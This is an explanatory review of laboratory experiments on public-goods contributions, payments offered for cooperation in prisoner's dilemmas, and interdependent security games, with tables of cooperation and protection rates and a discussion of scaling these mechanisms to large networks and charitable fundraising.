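When there is no target, contributions usually decline over the rounds. Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, summarise the usual pattern when subjects start with equal amounts of money. They contribute 40 to 60% of it at first, but only 15 to 25% by the final round, when about 70% of subjects give nothing. Theory predicts no contributions in these games, because each unit is worth less to the contributor than it costs. People therefore contribute more than theory predicts when there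 is no target, but with a target they often fall short of the best outcome theory allows.

Dividing the proceeds differently can stop this decline. In an earlier experiment by Dong and colleagues, each member decided what shares of the group's output the other members should receive. Members couldn't affect their own shares this way, so they could reward contributors without losing money. Contributions averaged 80% of subjects' money and reached 92% in the last round. Falvey and colleagues found that the method also raised contributions when some members had more money than others.

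### Offers to pay for cooperation

James Andreoni and Hal Varian were the first to test the compensation mechanism in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player first offered to pay the other a chosen amount for cooperating, and then both decided whether to cooperate. The payoffs before any payments were as follows, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
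| **Player 1 defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Defecting gains player 1 an extra 3 and player 2 an extra 4, whatever the other does. If player 1 offers 4 and player 2 offers 3, the offers exactly cancel these gains, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Subjects could offer only whole numbers, which allows a second equilibrium with offers of 5 and 4, where each player does strictly better by cooperating.

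Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) report in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that letting players make offers raised the cooperation rate from 26% to 50%. Kass, Fatas and colleagues (2014) note in *The UN in the lab* that most of these offers were consistent with an equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

Charness and colleagues then ran a harder test with 144 students in three other prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, 32 subjects could make offers and 16 could not. Everyone played 25 rounds, changing partners within a group of four. In these games, offers that support cooperation usually leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium once the offers are made.

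In Game 1, for example, suppose player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Each player now wants to do whatever the other does. Theory still rules out mutual defection after these offers, but subjects may not think of the argument. If player 2 expected to end up with 24, they could offer 21 instead of 16. Player 1 would then do better by cooperating, whatever player 2 did, and player 2 could defect and get 60 − 21 = 39.

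The next table shows the results. A pair of offers is efficient here if it is consistent with a subgame perfect equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs if both cooperate | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
| Payoffs if both defect | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| Cooperation rate without offers | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation rate with offers | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |
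| Efficient pairs of offers, out of 400 | 169 | 197 | 266 |
| Both cooperated after an efficient pair | 54% | 60% | 29% |

Across the three games, 53% of the pairs of offers were efficient, and both players cooperated after about 45% of those, so efficient offers led to mutual cooperation in only about a quarter of all cases. Efficient offers were most common in Game 3, but players cooperated least there. Cooperation also raised the two players' total payoff by only 20 in that game, compared with 40 in the others.

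Minimal offers are efficient in theory, but they made cooperation much less likely. If both players in Game 1 offer 12, for example, player 1 gets 40 from either action when player 2 cooperates, but loses 8 by cooperating when player 2 defects. Equal offers worked best. In Game 1, both players cooperated in 16 of the 17 cases where the offers were efficient, equal and above the minimum. Subjects were more likely to cooperate the more the other player offered them, but the size of their own offer made no significant difference.

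Charness and colleagues mainly recruited students who had high grades or were studying mathematics or science, to improve the chance of seeing equilibrium offers. Other people might make efficient offers less often.

Payments seem to work better in simpler settings. Charness and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, where only one person controlled the outcome and others could pay that person to change it, the parties generally reached effective agreements. Kass and colleagues cite public-goods experiments in which subjects easily reached the efficient equilibrium under various compensation schemes.

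### Protection that depends on other people's protection

In *Interdependent security experiments*, Shafran (2010) tested a game like the one between airlines, where protection becomes more valuable as others acquire it. His 95 subjects were students at the University of Colorado. In the basic version, groups of seven played 15 rounds. Each player started a round with $0.30, could lose $0.24 of it, and could pay $0.04 for protection. The chance of a loss was 40% if nobody had protection and 8% if everybody did. For players who cared only about their average earnings, it was an equilibrium for everybody to buy protection and also for nobody to buy it.

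Other groups received one of two subsidies. The first paid half the cost of protection for everyone who chose it. The second was equivalent to giving two of the seven players free protection, so only the remaining five took part. The shares in the last column are calculated from the reported totals and treatment effects.

| Treatment | Others who must choose protection before it pays | Subjects who chose protection |
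|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 5 of 6 | 37% |
| Half the cost for everyone | 3 of 6 | 63% |
| Free protection for two players | 3 of the remaining 4 | 43% |

Free protection for two players had only a small effect on the other five, and Shafran could not rule out that chance differences between groups caused it. This result is consistent with the theory of tipping, which predicts that it would take five protected players, not two, to tip this group. Even with five, protection would be better for the remaining two by only a fraction of a cent. Neither subsidy eliminated the equilibrium in which no subject chooses protection.

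The two subsidies were about equally cost-effective. Each bought roughly 20 cases of protection per dollar beyond the unsubsidised rate, counting the free ones.

Groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3% of the first 15 rounds, and their choices didn't move towards one over time. Subjects seemed to respond more to luck than to one another. Those without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it after suffering a loss, but no more likely to buy it when it would have been the best response to the others' choices in the previous round.

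Shafran also tried a version in which both options were free and differed only in the chance of a loss, with the same expected payoffs as before. Groups reached an equilibrium in 10% of rounds, and the rate fell back to 4% when they returned to the original game. Having to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain loss therefore explains only part of the difficulty.

Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, found that coordination failures were common when players chose simultaneously, but less so when they could decide who moved first. A player who invests early can show the others that protection will be worthwhile for them. Groups also did better when each player could prevent their largest single threat through their own investment.

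In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007), Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues studied two-player security games in the form of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Chance affected whether subjects invested, but being able to learn the other player's choice affected it more.

### When the other player has to share the cost

A search found no experiments in which subjects could freely pay for another player's protection. The closest is an experiment by Kass and colleagues, in which a fixed rule makes each player pay part of the cost of the other's security measures.

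The 142 subjects, students at the University of Texas at Dallas, played in pairs as two countries facing terrorism. Each could choose prevention, which benefits both countries, or defence, which protects the country that chooses it but makes the other a more attractive target. They could also do nothing. Each player got 9 if both chose prevention and 5 if both chose defence. If one chose defence and the other chose prevention, the first got 13 and the second got 1.

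Prevention cost 6, and the rule transferred between 0 and 3 of that cost to the other player. When both players chose prevention, the transfers cancelled out. Skipping prevention remained the best choice for a self-interested player under all four versions of the rule, but a larger transfer reduced the gain from skipping it. Subjects played 20 rounds with the same partner, then a final round with a new partner for ten times the money.

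| Part of the cost paid by the other player | Gain from defence if the other chooses prevention | Chose prevention, rounds 1–20 | Chose prevention, round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 4 | 56% | 26% |
| 1 of 6 | 3 | 54% | 11% |
| 2 of 6 | 2 | 72% | 39% |
| 3 of 6 | 1 | 89% | 69% |

Only the largest transfer had a clear effect on prevention in both the first and the last round. Sharing a sixth of the cost didn't help at all. The results also show that a rule can improve behaviour without changing the equilibrium. When the other player paid half, most subjects passed up a gain of 1 from defecting, even when they had a new partner and no future rounds.

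A slightly stronger rule would have changed the equilibrium too. If the other player had to pay 5 of the 6, a player would do better with prevention whatever the other chose, getting 9 rather than 8 if the other chose prevention, and 6 rather than 5 if the other chose defence.

This still differs from voluntarily paying for someone else's antivirus software, because subjects could not refuse to pay or choose how much to offer, and prevention by either country directly reduced the threat to both.

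### From small groups to large networks

The subjects in these experiments knew the payoffs and usually saw the results of each round before playing the next, so when they failed to coordinate, it wasn't because they didn't know what cooperation was worth. Better information alone may not solve the problem in a larger network either.

When every payment is necessary, large groups are also less likely to raise the full amount. If each member independently pays their share with a probability of 95%, five people raise the full amount 77% of the time, but 50 people do so only 8% of the time. On the ring, as many as 99 players can each pay about 0.0101 to protect one node. At the same 95% rate, the probability that all 99 pay would be less than 1%.

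A safety margin would help. If each of the 99 offered 0.0115 instead, 87 payments would be enough, and the node would almost certainly get protection. But each player would know that their own payment was unlikely to matter, and could save money by withholding it. Alberti and Cartwright found that groups of five succeeded least often in a similar situation, where members had to give a lot but no one person's contribution was essential.

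None of these experiments placed subjects on a network where different players benefit from different actions. In Shafran's groups, for example, each player's risk depended on how many of the others had protection, not on which ones. The results therefore can't show whether people would recognise which distant computer was worth paying for, or how they would divide their money among several.

Evidence about people whose values are private comes mainly from fundraising. *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods* (2016) reports a field experiment with an Australian charity, Life Goes On. When the campaign had no seed money (funds already in place at the start), offering rebates and refunds increased both the number of donors and the average gift. These donors spent their own money and had not been told what the project was worth to one another. The charity didn't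 know these values either, so the size of the gifts can't show whether donors gave the efficient amount. Laboratory experiments can measure efficiency because the experimenter sets each person's benefit.
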